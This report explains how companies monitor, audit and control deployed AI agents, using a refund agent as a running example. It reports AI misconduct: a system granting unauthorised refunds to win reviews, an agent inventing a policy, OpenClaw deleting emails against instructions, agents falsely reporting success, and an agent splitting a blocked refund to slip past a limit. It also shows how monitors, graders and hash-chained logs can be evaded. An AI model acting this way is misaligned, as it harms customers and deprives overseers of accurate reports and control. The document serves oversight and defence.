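# How well companies control the AI systems they have deployed: monitoring, verifiable audit and runtime intervention

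## What does it mean to control an AI system after deployment?

Companies now use AI systems to answer customers, change records, write code and move money, often without a person approving each step. A deployed AI system is an AI model that an organisation has put into real use, together with its instructions, data connections and software. Controlling such a system means having measures that prevent unwanted actions, detect the ones that happen anyway, or correct them afterwards. Most of the vocabulary of control comes from accounting, where auditors have long had to judge whether a company's safeguards work.

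Testing an AI system before release is not enough to control it after deployment. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers mostly run these tests in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. The same input can produce different outputs. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. The model is also often part of a larger system and workflow that the usual benchmarks do not measure.

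The stakes are higher when an AI system can act. An AI agent is a deployed AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a database query, a payment or an email. The model only produces text. In a tool call, that text names a program and gives the details of the request, which the software around the model passes on. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposal for a layer that authorises agents' actions, distinguishes producing text, which yields information, from executing an action, which has consequences. Historically, a person stood between the proposal of an action and its execution, but an agent combines the two steps.

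Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that may refund up to $200 without approval. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and sends the payment system a tool call with the order number and a refund amount of $85. The payment system then issues the refund. If the lamp had cost $340, the rule would require an employee to approve the refund first.

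### Who is responsible for the agent

Such an agent usually involves more than one company. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider from the deployer (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. If the retailer buys a finished refund agent, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer builds the agent for itself on a licensed model, it is both, because "putting into service" includes supply for own use. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the definition of a provider doesn't specify how involved a company must be to count as the provider of a system that someone else developed for it.

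The split matters for control because neither party can see or change everything. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from the accounting and auditing committee behind a widely used internal-control framework, warns that buying from a vendor limits a company's view of training data, model updates and the vendor's own controls. The retailer holds the payment account and answers to the customer, and it will struggle to shift the blame to the software. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal held the airline liable for the chatbot's false statements, as the trade publication CMSWire recounts.

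### What auditors mean by a control

A control is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects an unwanted event. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, defines the first two kinds. Preventive controls aim to stop errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls aim to find those that have already occurred. An auditing glossary from McGraw Hill adds corrective controls, which remedy problems that detective controls have found. Shared Assessments' *Corrective Control* (2021) reproduces a slightly broader definition from US bank regulators, which includes reducing the chance of a recurrence.

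For the refund agent, a preventive control might be a check in the payment system that rejects any refund above $200 unless an employee has approved it. A detective control would be a nightly comparison of refunds against orders. Corrective controls would be recovering a wrongly paid $340 refund and fixing the instruction that led to it.

An agent's speed affects the relative value of preventive and detective controls. If an agent issues 40 refunds an hour around the clock, a fault that starts just after one nightly comparison can affect 960 refunds before the next. Even if each refund stays within the $200 limit, the total could reach $192,000. A human clerk with the same misunderstanding would do far less damage in a day. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, revised in 2025, gives priority to preventive controls in federal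 agencies, and companies with fast agents probably have even more reason to do the same. They still need detective controls, because a preventive check catches only what its designer thought of.

Auditors test a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness, and a control can fail either test alone. Design effectiveness is whether the control would meet its objective if people and systems operated it as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether they do operate it that way, and whether the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

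The $200 check has a deficiency in design if it looks at each refund separately, because an agent can then settle a $380 claim with two refunds of $190, and the money goes out unapproved even though the check runs without error. If the check does add up refunds per order, but a software update disconnects it in March and nobody notices until June, the deficiency is in operation.

The second kind is easy to miss. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe an example from their own product, a control layer for agents that their company, Aurite AI, runs in private pilots. A component meant to verify records verified none for fifty days, but its status showed as ready throughout. The status signal depended on the absence of errors, and the component found none because it was checking nothing. Oswal and Cadeddu had a strong commercial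 reason to leave this out, which makes it one of the more believable details in the paper.

An auditor could have caught this by testing the control. AS 2201 ranks the tests from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again independently. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. For the refund agent, the strongest test might be to submit a $250 refund without approval and see whether the payment system stops it. Testing over a longer period also provides stronger evidence, because a check that worked one day may not have worked all quarter.

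Under the standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations. COSO expects this tolerance to widen for AI because its outputs are probabilistic, and says companies may come to define failure by ranges of acceptable error across several measures. That seems right for a judgment such as whether the lamp was really broken, but not for enforcing a $200 limit, which ordinary software can do by comparing two numbers.

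### Four claims about the same agent

A company that tells its board, its customers or its auditor that the refund agent is "under control" could mean any of four things:

1. We have a rule.
2. We can see what the agent does.
3. We can stop it.
4. An outsider can verify that the rule held.

These are four separate claims, not one claim made with increasing confidence, and a company can truthfully make one while the next is false.

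Suppose the retailer writes the $200 limit into its policy and the agent's instructions but adds no check in the payment system, and a persistent customer talks the agent into a $340 refund. Unless someone looks at the amounts in the agent's tool calls, nobody at the company will know. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* relays a similar case from a CNBC report, in which a customer-service system granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. The account is second-hand, but it fits a pattern that a written rule cannot reveal, in which small errors build up unnoticed over weeks. An agent can also state rules that do not exist. The support agent of Cursor, a maker of coding software, told developers that a subscription covered only one device. CMSWire reports that the agent invented the policy and that cancellations followed.

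A person who can see what an AI system is doing may still be unable to stop it. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Yue watched on her phone and sent repeated messages that failed to stop it, then ran to the computer it was operating on. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted her account on his weblog, and the OECD's incident entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. This was one person's inbox, not a company's system. The retailer would have the same problem if the employee on night duty could watch refunds on a dashboard but could not cut off the agent's access to the payment account.

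Suppose the retailer can now cut off the agent's access. The employee notices a run of odd refunds and does so within a minute, which ends the losses. Three months later, an auditor asks whether an employee approved every refund above $200 that quarter. The retailer produces its chat logs. ISACA, the professional association of information-systems auditors, calls such a record a transcript, not an audit trail, because it shows what the customer asked and what the system answered but not which checks ran in between. In ISACA's example, an internal assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay for an employee with no right to know, and the transcript shows nothing wrong. Even a fuller record would leave the auditor relying on the retailer's word if the retailer's staff could have edited it. Protection against editing is only one of the conditions that separate proof from an ordinary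 log.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, one of them lasting six hours. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to code changes that engineers had made with AI assistance. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code. These were coding tools rather than a customer-service agent, but outsiders are in the same position. Both accounts of the cause came from inside the company, and an outside reader has little means of choosing between them.

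Even the fourth claim establishes only that a rule was followed. Suppose an independent auditor confirms, from records that nobody could have altered, that no refund above $200 went out without approval. The agent may still have paid $200 to the same fraudster on ten different orders. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a refund request within the authorised limit passes every access check, but those checks cannot determine whether that particular refund needed a manager's decision or the customer's consent. Records of the agent's conduct alone cannot show whether the rule was well designed.

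### Why older controls fit agents poorly

Companies already have many controls on what people and programs may do. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that these controls fit AI agents badly because they were designed for either employees who join, change jobs and leave, or programs that someone installs once and runs for months.

An agent may exist only for a single refund conversation, so any control that needs a person to register it first will either go unused or become a bottleneck that people bypass. Some companies instead give the agent an employee's login, but then every record shows the employee issuing the refund. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioners' account from regulated finance, describes agents with their own accounts in a system designed for staff. Access reviews found permissions with no justification on file, because the system tied permissions to job roles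 and agents have no job description.

An engineer can read a conventional program and list every place where it calls the payment system. In an AI agent, a model picks the tool and fills in the amount at the moment of the call, so a network rule that lets the agent reach the payment system does not limit which payments it may make. The conditions that justified an authorisation at the start of a task may also no longer hold a few steps later, as *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) stresses.

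The third difference is that anyone with access to an interface can create an agent. The retailer's customer-service department may run an approved refund agent while someone in marketing connects another to the same payment account with a borrowed key. COSO also raises this concern and calls it "shadow AI". A control system that covers only the agents on its list misses the unapproved ones, which Oswal and Cadeddu consider more important.

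Separation of duties, the classic control that splits a task between two people so that neither can approve their own request, is also weaker when agents do the work. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the control becomes self-approval when agents can approve one another, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise rates two agents as a weaker safeguard than two people. One plausible reason is that two agents running on the same model may both accept the same forged receipt. A person can replace the second agent, but reviewers who face a steady stream of requests they did not initiate tend to start approving without reading. Controls over staff also rely implicitly on the risk of dismissal or prosecution, which agents do not face.

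COSO sees little need to change existing control frameworks for generative AI. It keeps all five components and seventeen principles of its 2013 framework and holds that generative AI changes the conditions in which controls operate but not the principles behind them. Oswal and Cadeddu want a new layer built around an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software intercepts each proposed action and allows, blocks or holds it. They sell such a layer, and they acknowledge that their paper measures no outcomes. The two positions are closer than they sound, because COSO describes what a company must achieve and leaves room for new mechanisms, while Oswal and Cadeddu accept that the older tools are correct for the users they were designed for. They also accept that simple checks inside the agent's own software suffice when its possible actions are few and fixed, it deals with no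 outside parties, and no outsider will ever need to be convinced that the checks worked.

The refund agent falls between these cases. The payment system can enforce a $200 limit on each refund, which is a very old kind of control, but the limit cannot establish which agent sent the request, whether the lamp was broken, or how many other agents have the same key.

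## What can a company see of its AI systems at work?

Monitoring means measuring what a deployed AI system does, continuously or at intervals. Like any other control, it misses agents the company has not listed, so it starts with an inventory of the AI systems in use and the tools and accounts each one can reach. Suppose the retailer lists nine agents and monitors all nine, but three departments have each connected one more. The dashboard still shows full coverage, although the company is monitoring only nine of its twelve agents.

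Some systems are missing from the list because employees use them privately. Rao and colleagues note that staff with approved AI tools may still use personal accounts for some queries. Other systems arrive inside purchased software. The maker of the retailer's help-desk program, for example, might add an agent in a routine update without anyone at the retailer deciding to deploy it. Participants in NIST's workshops asked when such a feature is too small a change to need monitoring, and the question is still open. A reasonable dividing line is whether the feature can act, so a feature that can write to the order database should be listed the day it arrives, while one that only summarises tickets can be listed later.

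*AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes building the inventory from records that monitoring software already collects, and argues that this would be more complete and current than any register kept by hand. It would catch an approved agent that someone forgot to register. But an agent produces these records only if someone has connected it to the monitoring software, and whoever set up an agent in marketing with a borrowed key had little reason to do that. The payment system is a better place to look for that agent, because it will show more refunds than appear in the approved agent's own records.

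### What a trace contains

The basic record is the trace, which links the steps of one run. Each step is a span, an entry with a start, a duration, a status and a link to the step that led to it. For the broken lamp, the trace might hold a span for the whole run and five spans within it: a model call that reads the customer's message, a tool call that looks up the order, a model call that compares the claim with the returns policy, the tool call to the payment system, and a model call that writes the reply. A typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, according to *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis.

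OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, has drafted standard fields for these spans. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, any error, and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A tool call gets its own span, which includes the tool's name.

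OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that software should leave out instructions, messages and replies unless the user opts in, because they are often sensitive and expensive to store. The details of a tool call and its result are also opt-in. A retailer that switches on standard tracing and changes no settings will therefore record that the agent called the refund tool at 14:02 and that the call succeeded, but not that the amount was $340. Where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping this content in separate storage with its own access rules and putting only a reference in the trace.

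The payment system records the amount, but someone then has to match two sets of records. Rao and colleagues list such split logging as a main barrier to monitoring operations. It occurs even within a single product. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. A shared vocabulary would help, but it is unfinished. In a vendor's blog post, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

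*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers run agents, gives an example of how joined records help trace a failure to its cause. Several agents share the work on a refund. The agent that checks the policy approves the claim but labels a field "reason" where the payment tool expects "refund reason code", so the tool rejects the request. An engineer with only the payment tool's log would see that the payment failed. The joined record also shows the wrong label, which the policy-checking agent wrote about a third of a second before the failure.

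### From traces to alerts

A metric is a number computed over many spans, such as calls per hour, the share that end in an error, or the number of tokens used. An alert is a rule about a metric. If the refund agent normally pays out about $2,400 an hour, the retailer might set an alert for payouts above $4,000 an hour. A fault that made the agent pay $200 forty times an hour would trigger the alert within the first hour, long before the nightly comparison.

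Such alerts work for faults that change the volume, the speed or the number of errors, but many agent faults change none of these. Wang and colleagues describe an expense agent that reads a receipt, classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every step completes normally. In another of their examples, a scheduling agent cancels a patient's appointment before confirming a new one, then finds no free slot, yet each tool call returns a success code. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that engineers usually treat a service that returns this code as healthy, but for an agent the code is no evidence that the action was right. The damage can also surface late, as when an outdated record read at step 3 causes a failure at step 18.

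Early detection matters more when an action cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues ran an agent 96 times on small business tasks, 72 of them with a fault they had planted. When the agent learned only at the end that it had failed, it repaired the final result in nearly every run, but half of the runs included an unsafe operation, such as changing the wrong customer's order. When a detector read the whole trace as it grew and interrupted the agent, the share of runs without an unsafe operation rose from 50% to 87.5%. The detector found all 72 faults and raised no false alarms. The planted faults came from a short list that the researchers wrote themselves, so a company should not expect its own monitoring to do as well on real faults.

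### What there is to measure

NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, sorts monitoring into six categories. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme. The report carefully describes what practitioners find difficult, but it does not count how many companies have each difficulty. Its literature review stops at June 2025, before many of today's agents existed.

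The table gives the six categories, each with a measure that the retailer could take.

| Category | Question | A measure for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of reviewed refunds that match the returns policy |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Response time, and minutes of downtime per week |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Share of customers who write again about the same refund |
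| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Number of messages that try to override its instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and controls? | Share of refunds above $200 with an employee's approval on file |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Difference in refusal rates between groups of customers |

Practitioners mostly know what they want to measure about functionality and ask how to measure it, but for compliance they ask what to measure.

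Two of the gaps in the report concern other companies more than technology. One is the buyer's limited view of a supplier's model, which COSO also warns about. Suppliers sometimes cannot share more, because activity logs may contain personal data or fall under privacy promises to other customers. Explaining the refund agent's errors may require both the retailer's knowledge of which refunds went wrong and the provider's knowledge of when it changed the model. The other gap is that the workshops left open who should monitor a system and who can act on any problems found. For the refund agent, the retailer is the sensible choice, whatever its contract with the provider, because the retailer loses the money.

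### Drift and late answers

Drift is a change in a system's behavior over time even though the company has changed nothing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists three causes: the provider updates the model without notice, customers start to send different requests, or the model's input grows so long that quality falls. None of these raises the error count. In the paper's example from 2023, developers learned from a developer forum that OpenAI's GPT-4 was following instructions differently. The change had begun about a week earlier, and no alert had fired.

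The trace may also fail to show that a model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that a provider can change a hosted model while keeping its version and address the same, so the trace would record the same model name as before.

Suppose the provider updates the refund agent's model on 1 March, and the agent becomes more likely to believe a customer who sends no photo of the damage. The share of claims it approves rises from 70% to 76%. The cause might be drift or a bad batch of lamps. To find out which, the retailer needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each decision. Here that is whether the lamp was broken, which the retailer learns when someone at the warehouse opens the returned parcel, perhaps three weeks later. By then, at 40 refunds an hour, the agent has issued about 20,000 more. For cheap items, the retailer may tell customers to keep the goods, and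 then it never finds out. It also learns little about claims that the agent wrongly refused, because those customers may just give up. For a system like this one, missing ground truth and the detection of drift are largely the same problem, although Rao and colleagues treat them as separate barriers.

The retailer can partly avoid this wait by keeping a fixed set of old requests whose right outcomes people have already settled, and running the agent on them regularly. *RADE* (2026) measures drift as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as refunding, refusing or passing the case to a person. If 15 of 500 stored requests change outcome, the drift is 3%, and an employee can read all 15. A changed outcome may be an improvement, so it is only a reason to inspect the case. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the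 retailer should first run the set twice on an unchanged version to learn how much variation is normal.

*AI Assurance* (2026) argues that these tests have to run on a schedule as well as at the retailer's own releases, because the provider may not announce an update. But *RADE* notes that its measure cannot detect a change within the same outcome, so an agent that correctly approves a refund but gets the amount wrong shows no drift. A fixed set of old requests also won't include a kind of claim that customers began making last week, so the paper recommends using a fresh set as well.

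### Grading with a second model

For new cases, many companies have a second model grade the work of the first. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, shows the usual arrangement. The grader receives the task, a checklist of rules and the recorded trace. For each rule, it returns a pass or fail, a severity, the relevant step and the evidence. A single failed rule fails the grader's part of the assessment.

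A grader without the full trace can appear to detect faults that it cannot distinguish from normal runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated 400 runs of a support desk and planted faults in some of them. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A grader given only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs at exactly the same rate because the text it was given was identical. An unapproved refund of $340 and a proper one of $85 can both end with "Your refund is on its way", so the retailer's grader needs the trace, including the contents that standard settings leave out.

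Even graders that read more can do badly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly report success. On a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with each method allowed to flag 10% of runs, a simple statistical detector found 72% of the false successes. The strongest model grader found 13%, hardly better than flagging runs at random. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, and the proportion could be far higher in practice if false successes are rarer than in the test, where the published figures imply they made up about 7% of runs. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, and the detector still caught 72% of false successes and wrongly flagged the same share of other runs, only about 1 flag in 75 would be correct.

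A grader's errors also distort the overall score, in a way that simple arithmetic can correct. Suppose the retailer's grader passes 90% of the correct decisions and also 30% of the wrong ones. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the grader will pass 87% of its decisions (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30). If the agent's accuracy collapses to 50%, the grader will pass 60%. The grader is too harsh on a good agent and too kind to a bad one, and a fall of 45 points shows up as a fall of 27. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true figure with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

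true accuracy = (share passed − share of wrong decisions passed) ÷ (share of correct decisions passed − share of wrong decisions passed)

For the retailer, this gives (0.87 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.95. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compares model graders with human reviewers on a live transaction agent. It likewise argues that companies should use a grader's measured miss rate to correct the quality they report, not just publish the miss rate beside it.

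The 90% and the 30% have to come from cases that people have also graded, and they may not hold for long. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of error rates for two different models can make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. A retailer runs this risk if it measures its grader's error rates in January and uses them to judge a new model in June.

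Model graders still need human checking, which reduces the labor they save. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade one another's answers to exam questions and calculated how many human labels each pairing would need to measure accuracy to a given precision. Only 6 of 56 pairings needed fewer labels than having people check a random sample directly. On a second exam with images, none did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it to measure GPT-5.5's accuracy would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a grader that passed nearly every answer would be right about 80% of the time. Exam questions have one known answer, and grading refunds may be harder or easier. Graders are still useful for finding cases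 to review, but their scores are weaker evidence of an agent's error rate than they appear.

### How many cases people must read

People can read only a sample, and a sample must be large to catch rare errors. Suppose 1 refund in 1,000 goes wrong and a supervisor reads 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 reviews. The refund agent handles that many refunds in just over three days, but reading them at five minutes each takes 250 hours.

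Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 refunds therefore rules out only error rates of 1% or more, at the usual 95% confidence. If 1% of refunds were wrong, a sample of that size would still miss every error about one time in twenty, and for this agent 1% is nearly ten wrong refunds a day. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor recognises every error. A supervisor who notices four out of five needs about 3,750 reviews for the same 95% chance. If the trace doesn't show whether a lamp was broken, the supervisor can't find out by reading it.

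Companies can improve their chances of finding errors by reviewing the riskiest cases first. Suppose 10,000 refunds contain ten errors, and eight of these are among the 1,000 refunds that are large or come from customers with many earlier claims. A supervisor who reviews 300 refunds chosen at random from all 10,000 has a 26% chance of finding at least one error. Choosing the 300 from the riskier group raises that chance to about 94%.

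Selecting cases this way gives a biased picture. On average the supervisor will find two or three errors in 300, a rate of 0.8%, which is eight times the agent's overall rate. Reporting that figure to the board as the agent's error rate would alarm it for no reason. A worse problem is that nobody reads the 9,000 ordinary refunds, so a new kind of fault that starts there will go unnoticed. Faults can also go unnoticed if the company reviews only the cases in which the agent reports low confidence. Choi and colleagues found that models' stated confidence roughly tracked their accuracy but was often far too high, so some errors will be among the confident answers.

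Their remedy is to divide the cases into groups, review a random sample from each, and weight each group's error rate by its size. In the example, 10% of refunds have an error rate of 0.8% and the other 90% have a rate of about 0.02%, which gives the correct overall rate of 0.1%. The precision of the estimate also depends on how many cases are sampled from each group. With 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues could estimate a model's accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, but only to within 4.6 points when they sampled the same number from each group.

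Proportional sampling is good for measuring the error rate but is a poor way to find errors, because 270 of the supervisor's 300 reviews would go to ordinary refunds. A company that wants to do both should keep a random sample to estimate the error rate it reports and a separate risk-based sample to find errors it can fix.

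## What makes a record proof rather than a log?

A record is proof to the extent that an outside auditor can check it without trusting the retailer. What a supervisor learns from sampled refunds depends on the trace being complete and unaltered. The retailer's staff can usually assume that it is, but an auditor has less reason to, because the retailer chose what the software records and its engineers can often edit the trace.

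### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets one condition for auditability for each part of the verdict an auditor has to reach. A complete verdict identifies an action, the circumstances in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the refund agent's record could fail |
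|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a refund but no amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | The log shows the payment but not the blocked attempt before it |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rule? | The log does not show who approved the refund |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that called the payment system but not whoever gave it the task |
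| Evidence integrity | Can I trust the record? | An engineer can change the amount afterwards |

For the first condition, Nian and colleagues use two measures. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of necessary fields kept for the recorded actions. Suppose reconstructing a refund takes five fields: time, tool, order number, amount and result. A trace with standard settings may record every refund but keep only the time, tool and result. Its coverage is 100% and its fidelity is 60%, so a company that reports only coverage will make its record look more complete than it is.

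Lifecycle coverage means recording retries, approvals and handovers, which logs often leave out. Suppose the payment system blocks a $350 refund and the agent then splits it into two of $175. A log of successful payments would show two ordinary refunds but omit the blocked attempt, which is the only thing that makes them suspicious. If a log shows no approval step, the auditor can't tell whether nobody approved the refund or nobody recorded the approval, a problem Nian and colleagues acknowledge is unsolved. ISACA also wants the record to show which model, configuration and data were active at the time, since the retailer may have changed all three before the auditor asks.

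The framework is most useful as a checklist for finding gaps. Nian and colleagues argue, without formal proof, that any sixth condition would either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a company collects evidence. They leave each company to decide how much coverage or fidelity is enough, and they have not yet fully audited a single system using all five conditions.

Nobody knows how many deployed systems would fail. As indirect evidence, Nian and colleagues ran their own security scanner on six open-source agent projects and got 617 findings, 64% of them about tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings are security weaknesses, not missing log fields, and the count may include many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on the OpenClaw assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of the 680 findings as likely false.

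### Rules that a log cannot decide

Suppose a retailer requires an employee to approve every refund above $200. Its log entry for a $350 refund gives the time, the order number, the amount and the words "approved: yes", but not who approved it. The approver may have been an employee, the refund agent that made the request, or a second agent. The entry would be the same in all three cases, so no analysis of the log can establish whether the retailer followed its rule.

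Nian and colleagues call a rule undecidable in this situation, and treat that as a third possible result of a check, alongside "comply" and "violate". If a field that the rule needs is missing from every step that could supply it, nobody can decide from the record whether the rule was followed. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that logging more entries doesn't help if they all lack that field. Ten million entries can't settle whether a single refund above $200 complied with the rule if none of them records the approver's name.

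The formal definition makes the rule undecidable for the record as a whole, even though an $85 refund clearly needed no approval. A sensible auditor could instead check the refunds one at a time and clear all those of $200 or less, but could not tell whether the larger ones complied. The rule was written only for those larger refunds, so this would help the retailer little.

The remedy takes little work if it comes before the agent goes live. Someone lists the fields needed to check each rule. For the approval rule, these are the amount, the approver's identity, the time of the approval and the time of the payment. If the retailer has eight rules and its log has the fields to check only six, the retailer knows that a quarter of its rules can't be audited. Adding the missing fields next quarter will not help with this quarter's refunds. An email might show who approved the $350, but the auditor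 would then have to find out who could have edited it.

All of this applies to rules that a machine can check, such as "approval before payment". Checking a rule that the agent must treat customers fairly requires judgment, whatever fields the record contains.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Once the log has the right fields, the auditor has to consider whether anyone has changed them. Nian and colleagues rank a record's protection on four levels:

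- **Level 0:** Nothing reveals an edit.
- **Level 1 (append-only):** The system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries, but no calculation ties the entries together.
- **Level 2 (hash-chained):** Each entry depends on a code computed from the previous one, so an edit breaks the links that follow.
- **Level 3 (signed):** Digital signatures let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it.

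The code in a hash chain comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a library. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. To build a chain, the software includes each entry's hash in the input for the next entry's hash.

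A toy version of the hash multiplies the previous entry's hash by 31, adds the order number and the refund in dollars, and keeps the last four digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so it starts from zero.

| Entry | Order | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1041 | $85 | 0 × 31 + 1041 + 85 = 1126 | 1126 |
| 2 | 1042 | $350 | 1126 × 31 + 1042 + 350 = 36298 | 6298 |
| 3 | 1043 | $60 | 6298 × 31 + 1043 + 60 = 196341 | 6341 |

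Suppose a manager changes the second refund to $150, so that it seems to have needed no approval. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 36098, which gives a hash of 6098, but the log has 6298. If the manager also changes that hash to 6098, the calculation for the third entry gives 0141, but the log has 6341.

The manager can fix that too, by writing 0141 into the third entry. The chain is then consistent again, and nothing in the file shows that it ever held other numbers. An ordinary computer can also quickly recompute a chain of a million entries. An owner who recalculates every hash after the edit therefore escapes detection, unless someone outside has kept the old final hash, 6341. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

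(The toy function has a further weakness. An editor who lowered the refund by 200 and raised the order number by 200 would get the same hash. SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.)

### What the hash leaves out

A chain protects only the fields that go into the hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a portable file format for proving what an agent did. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each entry's hash covers seven fields, including the tool's name, the time and the cost of the action. The hash leaves out the action's inputs, outputs and errors so that companies can shorten or redact them without breaking the chain.

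The size of a refund is an input, so the manager could change $350 to $150 in an AIVS log and every hash would still match, unless the retailer had also recorded the amount as the action's cost. Stone recommends storing any JavaScript that an agent runs, along with its hash, as cryptographic proof of the exact code. But both are stored among the unprotected inputs, so someone editing the log could replace them together.

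*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, avoids this problem by hashing the entire previous record. But for privacy reasons, the format stores only hashes of inputs and outputs, and an auditor can't read an amount from a hash. The retailer has to keep the original details in a separate system so that the auditor can hash them and check that the result matches the trail. If the retailer loses the originals, the auditor can still use the trail to prove that some refund request existed, but can't determine whether the $200 rule was followed.

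Hashing may also fail to hide content that has few possible values. A refund of up to $500, for example, has only 50,000 possible amounts, so someone who knows the other details of the request could hash it with each amount and see which hash matches. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse the hash to recover the content, which is true of a long message but not of a request like this one.

Privacy law creates another difficulty, because customers may have a right to get their personal data erased. In Sharif's format, the company replaces the erased record with a marker that keeps the original's hash, so that a verifier can accept the break in the chain. A dishonest retailer could use the same marker to delete the record of an embarrassing refund, so an auditor should ask for the customer's erasure request for each marker.

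### Signatures, witnesses and checkpoints

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that data. If an outside firm signs the final hash, 6341, the retailer can't produce that firm's signature on 0141.

If the retailer holds the private key, it can rewrite the chain and sign it again. The new log would still be at Level 3 because the scale ranks only the technique, although who holds the key matters more to an outside auditor.

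AIVS has two further weaknesses. The public key is in the same file as the log, and Stone warns that nothing in the format proves whose key it is, so a forger could substitute a new key pair. The draft's verification steps also check the entries and the signature separately, without recomputing the session's overall hash from the entries and comparing it with the signed one. A verifier who followed them exactly could accept an altered log with an old, genuine signature. The missing comparison is easy to add, and an auditor should check that the software does it.

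Several proposals keep the signing key from the agent. In Hood (2026), the platform that operates the log signs each statement, so an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. Sharif similarly recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write and sign the records, and argues that this component has no incentive to alter them. This is a good defence against a misbehaving agent, but the retailer can still change the records if it runs the gateway.

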